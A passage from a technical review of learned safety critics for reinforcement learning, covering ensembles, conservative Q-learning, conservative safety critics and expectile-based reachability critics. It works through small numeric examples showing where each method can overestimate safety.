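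Using more critics also rejects more safe actions, because independent critics need separate data and each one has less to learn from. The next table divides the 16 transitions per action among N critics and gives each action the lowest of their N scores. The third column shows how often at least one action in the four-action state gets a non-negative score. The last column shows how often a safe action with a value of +0.2 gets one.

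| Critics | Transitions per critic | Unsafe state has an action scored safe | Action worth +0.2 scored safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 77% | 98% |
| 2 | 8 | 43% | 85% |
| 4 | 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5% | 11% |

The critics in an ensemble usually train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the course of training. Taking the minimum then corrects for differences between networks. On the icy ledge, if the log contains no slide for some action, all the critics learn that the action is safe, and the minimum over a hundred of them is still near 0.5.

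Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, trained an ensemble of reachability critics, which estimate the worst future cost. They trained a safety policy in simulation, then used its critics to decide when it should take over from another policy still learning to reach goals. Each critic outputs a set of quantiles instead of one number. A quantile is a value that the outcome stays below with a given probability, so the set describes the range of possible outcomes.

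Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues based their method on Truncated Quantile Critics, an algorithm that pools the quantiles of several reward critics and discards the highest ones before computing the target, to prevent overestimation. A cost critic would need to discard the lowest quantiles for the same protection, and discarding the highest would repeat the sign error. The researchers updated each reachability critic separately and floored every quantile at the present cost. All critics in the ensemble trained on the same batches and started from different random weights.

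Quantiles solve one of the problems from the previous section, where averaging later outcomes before applying an earlier state's cap hid the danger. For the car that had an equal chance of a worst margin of 0.1 or −0.6, a critic that keeps the outcomes separate can apply the cap to each and recover both values. The filter can then use the bad outcome directly. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues compared the mean of the worst 10% of the predicted outcomes with a threshold. This guards against bad luck that the critic has learned to predict, but missing data remain a problem, since a critic trained on data with no slides won't predict one.

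They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated drone, both of which fail under random actions. They used four pretrained safety policies for the cart and three for the drone, each in three exploration runs. The worst cart run had 27 failures in 500,000 steps and the worst drone run had 7 in a million steps, while some runs had none. One of the cart's safety policies had no failures in any of its three runs, while the worst had more than 25. When they examined the cart's failures, they found that the safety policy had always been in control at the time, so the switch to it had come too late.

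Before a typical failure, the critics that estimate the time needed to reach a stable region disagreed strongly. The paper takes this as a sign that the safety policy had trained too little on such states, and proposes including the disagreement in the switching rule. Even critics with shared data can therefore give a useful warning. They gave none on the icy ledge, however, because the data there were plentiful but happened to contain no slide.

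Özalp argues for replacing the ensemble with a single critic that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the one-step target. The target uses the mean minus β standard deviations. A corollary in the paper shows that this prevents overestimation if β is at least the largest standard deviation divided by twice the softening parameter of the maximum. Neither this condition nor the paper's bound on the overestimation gives a finite value for the hard maximum of the safety target.

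In addition, the penalty measures the spread of the targets, not the critic's error. Braking on the icy road has two possible targets, 1.0 and −2.6, with a standard deviation of 1.8. With β = 0.5, the penalty lowers the score from −0.8 to −1.7 even if the critic has unlimited data and its estimate is exact. If an action's recorded outcomes happen to be identical, the penalty is zero, even if there are only a few of them.

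### Measured errors in cost critics

The largest body of evidence on trained cost critics comes from constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. This cost is a discounted sum, whereas a reachability cost is the worst cost ahead, but the error has the same direction in both cases. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that once the policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm updates it to lower the estimated cost, and so favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

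They measured the error in two standard methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts how far the policy may change in one update, and PID Lagrangian adjusts the weight of the cost with a feedback controller. At points throughout training, they compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low for both methods across the environments they tested. They present the errors as curves over training time, without a summary number.

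These curves show the total error, and the minimisation is only one possible source of it. Gao and colleagues observe that a critic with random starting values probably begins below the true cost in dangerous regions. Its estimates would then also be too low early in training, until it catches up. Neither CPO nor PID Lagrangian takes an explicit minimum over actions in its targets, so the bias has to enter through the changing policy.

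Their correction stores recent states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an artificial cost to any state that resembles them. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic's estimates are lower than the costs measured in sampled runs of the current policy, and falls when they are higher. In their tests, the corrected estimates were significantly higher than those of the uncorrected methods, and the error approached zero. On four simulated robots that had to run without exceeding a speed limit, the method kept the cost below the permitted 25 throughout training. Each result covers six training runs of ten million steps.

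This correction is meant to make the average error zero, but in the four-action state an estimate with zero average error still scored an unsafe state as safe 36% of the time. The extra caution is also temporary, because Gao and colleagues multiply the weight by γ^n at the nth update to guarantee convergence. For γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.00004 after 1,000 updates, and in the limit the critic returns to the ordinary solution.

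Replacing the artificial cost with the same constant in every state worked less well. The agents earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant does not distinguish more dangerous states from less dangerous ones, so a higher estimated cost need not make the policy safer.

Some work on safe reinforcement learning corrects only the reward critic. *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains a drone to hover using a reward critic designed to reduce overestimation and a standard cost critic. Qi, Yang and colleagues reason that a critic that predicts a distribution would not suit the cost, because the cost limit is a fixed number. The estimated cost can still be wrong when the limit is fixed. A second policy adjusts the drone's actions to lower the estimated cost, so it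 favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as the reward policy favours actions whose reward the critic overestimates.

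## Conservative safety critics that penalise unfamiliar actions

Double estimators and ensembles help when critics make different errors about an action. If that action is rare in the training data, every critic has to extrapolate its score from other states and actions, and critics trained on the same data can all overestimate its safety. Conservative critics therefore add a penalty that makes unfamiliar actions score as less safe. One version of the penalty can give a lower bound on safety for every action. The version that researchers have applied to safety critics bounds only an average, and it can make a dangerous action look safer than it is.

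### Scores that no recorded outcome corrects

A log from careful drivers may contain hundreds of examples of gentle braking in a given state and none of a sharp turn at full speed. The network still outputs a score for the turn, as it does for any input. The maximum in the target tends to select whichever extrapolated score is most inflated. Training never corrects this error because it compares the critic only with recorded outcomes, none of which involve the turn.

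Sampling noise, by contrast, shrinks as the log gains more transitions for the same action. If an action is missing from the log, more data about other actions may not reduce its error. Suppose that, in the state where all four actions are worth −0.05, the drivers took three of them often enough for the critic to learn their values exactly. They never took the fourth, and its extrapolated score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The critic then scores the state as safe in 43% of training runs, no matter how much more data the drivers record for the first three. With ten unrecorded actions and independent errors, the figure is 99.7%.

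An agent that can act freely can try an unfamiliar action and learn from the outcome. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studies the offline case, where the agent can learn only from a fixed log. A safety critic faces a similar problem even when the system is running, because trying the action may cause the accident that the critic is meant to prevent.

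Kumar and colleagues measured the effect in BEAR, a method that keeps the learned policy close to the recorded actions but does not otherwise restrain the critic. Using logs from a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, they compared the critic's highest score among randomly drawn actions with its score for the logged action. On a log from a near-deterministic expert, the highest-scoring random action always scored above the expert's, and the gap grew during training. They report that such errors persist even with a million recorded transitions.

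### Conservative Q-learning and its pointwise bound

Their own method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the training objective. In its first form, each update chooses the critic that minimises

α E_μ[Q(s,a)] + ½ E_data[(Q(s,a) − y)²]

The first term is the average score of actions drawn from a distribution μ, which the designer chooses, multiplied by a positive weight α. The second is the usual squared distance from the target y. Both averages run over recorded states, since the targets never use scores from other states. The penalty therefore does not directly protect a system that later enters an unrecorded state.

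If a table stores the scores, the minimum has a simple formula. Let π_data(a|s) be the share of the records in state s that contain action a. Raising Q(s,a) slightly changes the first term at the rate αμ(a|s) and the second at the rate π_data(a|s)(Q(s,a) − y), with both rates multiplied by the frequency of s. At the minimum they cancel, so

Q(s,a) = y − α μ(a|s)/π_data(a|s)

where y is now the average of the recorded targets for that state and action. With α = 0.01 and μ spread evenly over four actions, an action that makes up half of the records loses 0.005, and one that makes up 1% of them loses 0.25. If the log lacks an action entirely, nothing balances the penalty, and its score falls without limit unless the program clips it. In a network, the formula holds only roughly, because actions share weights.

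The average recorded target can exceed the true average, because the log contains a limited number of outcomes. Kumar and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1−δ, the excess is at most a constant divided by (1−γ)√n, where n is the number of records for that state and action. The constant is larger when the outcomes vary more, as they do under random transitions. If the penalty is at least as large as this error bound for every state and action, no score exceeds what an update with the real transition probabilities would give. The critic is then at or below the policy's true value for every action in every recorded state. This is the condition Q ≤ TQ from the section on lower bounds, applied to a fixed policy and a sum of rewards. A sufficient weight is

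α ≥ (largest error bound) × (largest value of π_data(a|s)/μ(a|s))

The second factor is infinite if μ never chooses some recorded action, because that action has no penalty to cover its sampling error. If μ chooses evenly among m actions, the factor is at most m. More data reduce the error bound, and so reduce the weight required for the guarantee. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that every action occurs in every recorded state, so it doesn't cover the completely unfamiliar actions that motivate the method.

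### The second form bounds an average

Kumar and colleagues consider the first form needlessly pessimistic for training a policy, which requires only the policy's average value. Their second form also rewards high scores for recorded actions:

α (E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_data[Q(s,a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s,a) − y)²]

The solution in a table becomes

Q(s,a) = y − α (μ(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1)

An action that μ chooses more often than the recorded drivers did loses some of its score. An action that μ chooses less often gains some, up to α. If μ is the learned policy π, the average change over the policy's own choices is −α times

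Σ π(π/π_data − 1) = Σ (π − π_data)²/π_data

where the sums run over actions. The right-hand side is never negative, so the policy's average score comes out too low or exact. Kumar and colleagues state plainly that individual scores can be too high. They also prove that the recorded distribution is the only choice for the second average that keeps the bound valid for every policy.

With a limited log, the average reduction also has to cover the sampling error. The required α is an error bound divided by Σ (π − π_data)²/π_data, evaluated in the state that requires the largest α. As the policy approaches the recorded behaviour, the divisor goes to zero and the required α grows without limit, because the penalty vanishes but the noise in the recorded outcomes remains. For a policy that changes during training, the bound is proved only if the policy changes slowly.

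In the variant that Kumar and colleagues mainly test, μ gives each action a weight proportional to e raised to its score, so the penalty falls mostly on the actions with the highest scores. Suppose that the log contains four actions equally often and the targets are exact. Three actions are worth 0.2 and the fourth −0.1. The penalty pulls all four scores towards their average of 0.125. The fourth action's score rises to 0.01 with α = 1 and to 0.09 with α = 5. Both scores are positive, so a filter would allow the action. More data would not correct this error, because the targets are already exact.

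The same pull helps in the state where all four actions are worth −0.05. With 16 transitions per action, the penalty reduces the probability of a false-safe score from 77% to about 62% with α = 0.5 and 26% with α = 5. It does so because averaging over equally bad actions cancels much of the noise. Even with an unlimited α, the probability would still be 16%, which is the probability that the average of all four estimates is non-negative.

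For three hopper logs, Kumar and colleagues compared the value each critic predicted for its learned policy with the value the policy actually achieved. The table shows the predicted value minus the true value.

| Log | First form | Second form | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −151 | −43 | +3.7 million | +24,000 | +66 |
| Mixed | −23 | −11 | +15 million | +2,500 | +1,400 |
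| Medium | −157 | −7 | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4 |

Both forms of CQL underestimated on all three logs, the second form by much less. The ensembles overestimated enormously, even with 20 critics. Errors this large can arise in sums of rewards but not in a capped safety target. The figures are averages over recorded states, so they support the average bound but do not show whether individual actions were scored too high.

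The proofs cover tables, linear functions and a simplified model of neural networks, but Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. They also prove a "safe policy improvement" result, where "safe" means that the new policy earns at least nearly as much reward as the recorded behaviour, and the result does not cover failures.

### The penalty on a critic of failure probability

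*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the second form while an agent is still learning its task. Its critic Q_C estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, so overestimating is now the cautious error. The only safety information is a signal of 1 when the agent fails, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The goal is to keep the probability of failure per episode at or below a chosen limit χ.

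For a risk estimate, the penalty needs the opposite sign. Each update minimises

α (E_data[Q_C] − E_π[Q_C]) + ½ E_data[(Q_C − y)²]

which raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy favours and lowers it for actions that the log favours. Setting the derivative to zero as before gives

Q_C(s,a) = y + α (π(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1)

Suppose the policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, while the log contains both equally often. With α = 0.1, the estimated risk of action 1 shifts by 0.1 × (1.8 − 1) = +0.08, and the estimate for action 2 shifts by 0.1 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.08. The table applies these shifts to true risks of 5% and 12%, assuming exact targets.

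| | Policy | Log | True risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Action 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.057 | 0.121 |

The critic overestimates the policy's average risk by 0.064, as the theorem guarantees. But it ranks the two actions in the wrong order and estimates the risk of action 2, the more dangerous one, at a third of its true value. A filter that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk therefore selects action 2.

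The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues does search for the lowest estimated risk. In each state, it draws up to 100 actions from the policy, keeps those with an estimated risk at or below a threshold, and executes the one with the lowest estimate. If no action passes, it executes the one with the lowest estimate anyway. In the example, action 2 is almost certain to appear among 100 draws, so the system would run a 12% risk, whereas the policy without the filter would average 5.7%.

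New data may not correct this. If the filter keeps choosing action 2, that action comes to dominate the log. When 90% of the records contain action 2 and the policy's own preferences stay the same, the estimated risk of action 2 falls to about 0.03, while that of action 1 rises to 0.85. The recorded failures keep the target for action 2 at 0.12, but the penalty subtracts nearly all of α from it. The penalty can make the estimate too low by at most α, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their experiments, which would be a very large error in a probability.

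### Lemma 1 and Theorem 1

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use their critic to bound the failure probability after every policy update. Their proof uses the advantage of an action, A_C(s,a), which is its risk minus the policy's average risk in that state. Let F_old be the current policy's failure probability and F̂ the rate that the program measured in the previous round of episodes. The threshold for executing an action is

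ε = (1−γ)(χ − F̂)

An executed action has Q_C ≤ ε. Its estimated advantage is no larger than Q_C, because the average risk that the definition subtracts is not negative. Dividing by 1−γ and adding F̂ gives at most χ, and the same holds for the average over actions. To get from these estimates to true values, the proof adds ζ, the sampling error in F̂, and subtracts Δ, the average amount by which the critic overstates the advantage. Lemma 1 is therefore, with high probability,

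F_old + E[A_C]/(1−γ) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ)

Theorem 1 extends this to the updated policy. Each update may change the policy only by a limited amount κ, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A known result on policy changes then gives

F_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2κ) γ A_max/(1−γ)²

where A_max is the size of the largest average advantage that the new policy has in any state. If the critic's overstatement Δ is large enough to cancel the last term and ζ, the new policy's failure probability is at most χ.

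The experiments use γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, which make the factor in front of A_max about 1,400. The proof caps Q_C at 1 and so uses A_max ≤ 2, which means the last term can reach about 2,800. To cancel it, Δ would have to exceed 28. If the risk estimates stay between 0 and 1, Δ cannot exceed 2, so these settings cannot meet the guarantee's sufficient condition. The bound could still be informative if A_max were tiny, but the last term alone falls below 1 only when A_max is below about 0.0007.

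The condition on α has the same weakness as in conservative Q-learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues take the data to come from the previous policy, so the average overstatement depends on how much the policy changed in the latest update. If the sampling terms are zero, their condition is

α > 2√(2κ) γ / ((1−γ) D)

where D = Σ π(π/π_prev − 1) for the current policy π and the previous one π_prev, taken in the state where the policy changed least. For similar policies, D is about twice their KL divergence, or 0.02 at the limit. The condition then requires α to exceed about 1,400, compared with the 0.5 in the experiments. A tighter limit on policy changes makes this worse, because the numerator shrinks with √κ and D shrinks with κ. In a state where the policy did not change, D is zero and no finite α is enough.

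A very large α would not be practical either. Bharadhwaj and colleagues explain in their appendix that severe overestimation would leave no action below the threshold ε, so the program would stop acting. To avoid this, they limit sampling to 100 draws and then fall back to the lowest-risk action. But the fallback executes actions above ε, while the proof of Lemma 1 assumes that no executed action is above ε.

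The fallback is probably common when it matters most. The algorithm initially sets F̂ to χ, so ε is zero in the first round of training. If the agent fails more often than χ allows, ε is negative, and no correct probability can meet it. With χ = 0.05 and a measured rate of 0.03, ε is 0.0002, so the critic must distinguish risks much smaller than its likely error.

Lemma 1 also averages over actions that the updated policy may propose, but the filter has checked only actions that the old policy proposed and the program executed. The policy update has its own constraint that could close this gap, but the program enforces it only approximately, through gradient steps. The stated bound on ζ shrinks as 1/N with N samples, but the error in an average of independent samples usually shrinks only as 1/√N. The proof for the total number of failures uses that slower rate.

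The theorem does not account for neural network errors. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the guarantee is violated early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, although they consider it satisfied for most of the run. Discounting also understates distant risks, so a failure that is certain to occur at the end of a 500-step episode is assigned a risk of only about 0.007.

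### Experiments with conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks:

- A point agent and a car each had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps.
- A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it, and in another task without pushing it out of a marked area.
- A four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already keep it standing.

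They ran each method with four random seeds. The baselines were CPO (the constrained method from the previous section), an unconstrained learner, the same learner with 10 subtracted from its reward after a failure, and a filter that uses an ensemble of 20 safety critics. The conservative critic reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the ensemble also reached almost no failures, but later in training.

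With a lower χ, the agent failed less often but learned the task more slowly. Even with χ = 0, it failed quite often at first, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's approximation error early in training. They add that the method bounds the probability of failure, so it cannot rule failures out. The critic learns only from the failure signal, so an agent without earlier data has to fail a few times before it learns what to avoid. In the car task, adding 1,000 transitions labelled safe or unsafe before training reduced failures considerably.

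These results show that the complete method works better than the baselines, but they do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because no baseline is the same method with α set to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α = 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance, although in the tabular solution α = 5 shifts the estimates a hundred times as far as α = 0.05. The logged data may have resembled the current policy so closely that the penalty was small in all three cases, or the filter and the constraint on the policy may have produced most of the benefit.

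*Learning to be Safe* (2020), which appeared at almost the same time as *Conservative Safety Critics*, reduces unfamiliarity by collecting data. Its agent explores safe and unsafe states in a pre-training phase, then uses the resulting critic to stay safe while it learns a new task. In a simulated environment called drunk spider, the agent fell in only 1% of cases while learning. The method depends on having a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator, and on the new task resembling that setting.

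### Adding the penalty to the capped target

Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, compared the capped safety target with the training rules of these two methods on a double integrator and a simple car model. Both systems have known safe sets, so errors are easy to measure. With the same recorded data and five random seeds for each method, the capped target was more accurate and needed fewer samples, probably because it learns from the margin at every step, while a failure signal is zero until something goes wrong. Neither system has random transitions, so the comparison does not address transition noise.

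Chen and colleagues train an actor and use the critic's score for its action in place of the maximum score. They call this score an underestimate because it cannot exceed the critic's maximum, but the critic may overestimate both.

A designer could combine the capped target with either form of the CQL penalty. Larger values are safer again, so the penalty has its original sign. The first form gives

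Q(s,a) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a' of Q(s',a')} − α μ(a|s)/π_data(a|s)

with an average over the recorded next states. The penalty is never negative, so each score is at or below its own update. By the argument from the section on lower bounds, the critic is therefore at or below the exact solution for a world with the recorded frequencies. It is also a lower bound for the real system if the penalty for each action exceeds the amount by which the recorded frequencies inflate that action's update.

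On the icy ledge, the exact score is about −0.25, but an unpenalised critic gives the full margin of 0.5 to an action with no slide among its 100 recorded transitions. If the log contains four actions equally often and μ chooses evenly among them, each update subtracts α. The penalty accumulates around the loop, so the score of the action without slides settles at 0.5 − 100α. An α of 0.0075 is needed to bring it down to −0.25.

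If the ledge were perfectly safe, its true score would be 0.5, and α = 0.005 would be enough to bring the critic's score to zero. A weight that guards against the missing slide would then also block an action that never causes one. This caution is reasonable with 100 transitions, since a 1% risk would often produce no slides in the log. But the penalty depends on the proportions of actions in the log, not their number, so the same α would still block the safe ledge after 100,000 transitions per action with no slide.

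The second form has a different problem, because its bound on the average depends on the uncapped target being linear. Suppose the present margin is 0.1 and the next state has two actions worth 0.5 and −0.3. The policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, they appear equally often in the log, and α is 0.1. The penalty lowers the first score to 0.42 and raises the second to −0.22, so the average score under the policy falls from 0.42 to 0.356, consistent with the theorem.

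The program now caps each score at 0.1 before averaging, as it does when it samples the policy's next action. The correct average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.06, and the penalised average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.22) = 0.068. The cap cancels the reduction in the good action's score but not the increase in the bad one's, so the earlier state's target is too high. If the program averages over the policy's actions before applying the cap, the bound on the average still holds. Individual scores can still be too high in either case.

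In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to make CQL less pessimistic by replacing its one-step target with one that uses longer stretches of recorded behaviour. This moves the solution closer to the value of the policy that produced the log. They report that the method reduces excessive pessimism, yields a policy at least as good as the recorded one, and consistently outperforms one-step methods on D4RL, the benchmark of reward tasks that Kumar and colleagues also used. For a safety critic, this change could reduce the loss of up to α/(1−γ) on a safe ledge. It would also weaken the correction, which must outweigh the sampling error at every action, so a designer would need a separate check that the scores are still lower bounds.

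## Offline reachability critics that maximise only over recorded actions

A penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions after the network has extrapolated them. Another approach keeps those scores out of the training target by estimating the best next score only from actions in the log. It trains a second network to estimate an expectile, a statistic between the average and the maximum. Listing a state's recorded actions and picking the highest score rarely works, because a state described by continuous measurements almost never occurs twice.

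### From the average towards the maximum

The τ-expectile of a set of numbers x is the value m that minimises the average of

|τ − 1(x < m)| (x − m)²

where 1(x < m) is 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. Numbers above m therefore have weight τ and numbers below it have weight 1−τ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

τ × (average excess of x over m) = (1−τ) × (average shortfall of x below m)

With τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and m is the ordinary average. With τ = 0.9, a unit of excess counts nine times as much as a unit of shortfall, so m must rise to balance the two. In the first section, the car's three next actions had scores of −2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the log contains them equally often, the expectile is −0.40 for τ = 0.5, 0.13 for τ = 0.8, 0.33 for τ = 0.9 and 0.57 for τ = 0.99.

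Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, used this statistic in a learning method for sums of rewards. They prove that the learned value of a state never falls as τ rises and approaches the best value achievable with recorded actions as τ approaches 1, so it is at most that value for any τ below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the result as approximating the value of better-than-average actions.

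The same property helps a safety critic. An expectile never exceeds the maximum, so replacing the maximum with it cannot raise the target. If the program could average over the real next states, every converged score would be at or below the value that an update with the maximum would give it. This is the condition Q ≤ TQ from the section on lower bounds, so the critic would be a lower bound on safety, including for a policy that always takes the recorded action with the highest score. The proofs of Kostrikov and colleagues also assume exact averages, which a finite log does not provide.

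Unlike the maximum, an expectile depends on how often the log contains each action. Suppose braking has a value of 0.5 but makes up only 5% of the records in some state, and all the other records have a value of −0.5. The 0.9-expectile is −0.18, so the critic scores the state as unsafe although the log contains a safe action. Raising τ to 0.99 gives 0.34, but Kostrikov and colleagues note that a higher τ makes the optimisation harder. They used 0.9 for maze tasks, where the program has to combine parts of different recorded routes, and 0.7 for simulated walking and running. In a test of implementation choices, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ reduced the method's total return by 16.2%.

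### How lucky outcomes pass for good actions

When transitions are random, training one network, Q, by fitting an expectile directly to the sampled targets can overestimate an action's value. Suppose an action leads to a state worth +1 or −1 with equal chance. The 0.9-expectile m of these outcomes satisfies 0.9 × (1 − m) = 0.1 × (m + 1), so m = 0.8, although the true average is 0. This simple method treats a lucky outcome as if it were a better action that the controller could choose.

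On the icy road, the two possible targets for braking were 1.0 and −2.6. Their average is −0.8, but their 0.9-expectile is +0.64, so a filter would allow the car to brake. More data would not correct the score, because the error comes from using the expectile instead of the average. As τ approaches 1, the score approaches that of the best outcome, as if the controller could choose whether the tyres grip.

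Kostrikov and colleagues avoid this with two networks. One network, V, estimates an expectile of Q over the recorded actions in a state. The other, Q, learns from targets that contain V, using the ordinary squared loss. For a safety critic, the two steps are

V(s) = τ-expectile of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions a

Q(s,a) = average of (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), V(s')} over the recorded next states s'

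The squared loss makes Q an average, so lucky and unlucky outcomes offset each other before the expectile compares actions. An action that leads to +1 or −1 with equal probability now scores 0 before discounting, if the current margin is at least 1. The program caps each sampled target, so it learns the form of the equation that averages after capping.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested implicit Q-learning in a U-shaped maze where every move had a 25% chance of sending the agent to a random state. The log contained one optimal route and 99 routes of random actions. With τ = 0.95, the learned values closely matched the optimal ones. A method that only evaluated the recorded behaviour gave values that faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was much worse. On the D4RL benchmark, implicit Q-learning scored a total of 378.0 on the maze tasks, compared with 303.6 for conservative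 Q-learning. On the walking and running tasks, implicit Q-learning scored 692.4 and conservative Q-learning 698.5. These scores measure reward, so they show that the method can find good behaviour in a log, but not whether its values are too high.

### The noise that remains

Even with two networks, Q is estimated only from the transitions in the log, so the expectile still favours actions whose recorded outcomes were good by chance. Every action in the four-action state is worth −0.05, but if the log contains the actions equally often, the 0.9-expectile of the four estimates averages about +0.02. The critic then scores the state as safe in 62% of data sets with τ = 0.9, 47% with τ = 0.8 and 77% with the maximum.

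The same effect occurs with feedback on the icy ledge. Suppose the log contains 100 transitions for each action, and the numbers of recorded slides are 0, 1, 1 and 2. A critic with a maximum converges to +0.5, although the correct score is about −0.25. The ledge's value settles at +0.13 with τ = 0.9 and at −0.04 with τ = 0.8. The second value has the right sign, but the method gives a designer no way to know in advance which τ will be low enough. A τ chosen to make the ledge negative may also cause the critic to miss a rare escape route elsewhere.

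Separating chance from choice also depends on Q averaging over random outcomes. When each state-action pair occurs once in the log, the network can average only by treating similar records alike. A network flexible enough to fit every target exactly would make Q(s,a) equal to its single recorded outcome, and the expectile would again select the lucky ones. To limit errors in Q, Kostrikov and colleagues train two Q-networks and use the smaller score, but this does little when both networks learn from the same lucky record.

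A critic's scores for unrecorded actions can be unreliable even when its training targets exclude those actions. A safety filter may use the critic to score any action that the task controller proposes, and the score is an extrapolation if the action is unlike those in the log. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid this problem by training the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that score well. A filter would need a similar restriction.

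### Reachability critics trained this way

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the method to reachability in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. They use the cost convention, so the expectile must approach a minimum over actions instead of a maximum. Their reversed expectile gives weight τ to costs below the current estimate and 1−τ to costs above it, so it equals the negative of the τ-expectile of the margins. For margins of −2, 0.2 and 0.6, the costs are 2, −0.2 and −0.6, and the reversed 0.9-expectile is −0.33. They also train two cost critics and use the higher estimate.

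The critic divides states into feasible ones, where it predicts that some policy can avoid every violation, and infeasible ones. In feasible states, the policy imitates recorded actions that the critic scores as safe, with more weight on those that earn more reward. In infeasible states, it favours the actions with the lowest predicted cost. At run time, the policy proposes 16 actions and the program executes the one with the lowest estimated cost. This last step again takes a minimum over noisy estimates, although training on recorded data should keep the 16 candidates close to recorded behaviour.

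Zheng and colleagues' critic needs a signed cost for every state, but the benchmark they used, DSRL, records only whether a state is in violation. They therefore set the cost to −1 in allowed states and +25 in violations, which gives margins of 1 and −25. Because the equation averages margins, the critic scores an action as safe if its chance of immediate failure is below 1 in 26 and its future is otherwise safe. They chose 25 because the method worked best when the critic's average prediction was near zero, so the 1 in 26 threshold is not based on an acceptable level of risk.

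They compared the method with six others on 26 simulated tasks, averaging 20 episodes for each of three random seeds. The limit on total cost per episode was 10 or 5, depending on the task. Theirs was the only method to stay within the limit on every task, and its average cost was 35%, 10% and 25% of the limit in the three groups of tasks. On its hardest task, pushing a block with a simulated car, the cost was 8.9 per episode against a limit of 10, which is still some way from the method's aim of zero violations.

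Replacing the reachability critic with one that predicts the sum of costs lowered the reward on all eight tasks tested and usually raised the cost. In a toy navigation problem, a smaller τ shrank the set of states that the critic classified as feasible, as the theory predicts. These comparisons support using reachability and show the effect of τ, but they do not include the same critic with a plain minimum, so they do not measure how much optimism the expectile removed.

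*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* applies reversed expectile regression to a real car, on the stated grounds that minimising over all actions is optimistic about unfamiliar ones. Its cost combines the overlap between the car and an obstacle with a measure of whether the car is about to lose stability, so positive values again mean danger. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres. Mirroring the records and shifting them at random brought the data to about 4.4 million transitions, roughly 35% of them from collisions. Training used τ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99. The copies help a network learn symmetries but add no independent outcomes, so if the tyres happened to grip in all the manoeuvres of some type, they grip in the copies as well.

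The paper defines safety against the worst possible disturbance and proves by contraction that the resulting equation has a unique solution. Its training target, however, uses the next state that the drivers recorded, so the squared loss averages over the disturbances that occurred. On the icy road, the worst-case score of braking would be −2.6, while this target would train the critic towards −0.8. Both scores are negative, but an action with a small risk of disaster can have a positive average and a negative worst case. The contraction proof therefore does not show that the trained critic protects against the worst-case disturbances in the paper's definition.

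The researchers used the learned value as a safety cost while training a steering policy in simulation. In tests with ten random seeds, all three versions of the policy avoided collision every time. The full method completed the manoeuvre in every run, compared with 70% of runs for the version whose cost reflected only the present state and 90% for the version that used a simpler rule to adjust the cost's weight. On a slippery test track at about 15 m/s, the new policy had a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s and a peak yaw rate of 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 1.24 m/s and 32.1 degrees per second for a planner that followed a computed path.

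The new policy's highest learned cost was −0.031, against −0.022 for the planner. The critic produced both numbers, so they are not evidence that it is accurate. The directly computed costs are better evidence, and the new policy also did better on those, with −1.148 against −1.039 for collision and −3.966 against −2.563 for stability. The cost used in training is zero wherever the critic predicts safety, so a state that it wrongly predicts to be safe carries no penalty. The paper leaves learning that accounts for the critic's uncertainty to future work.

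### Raising the estimated cost of generated actions

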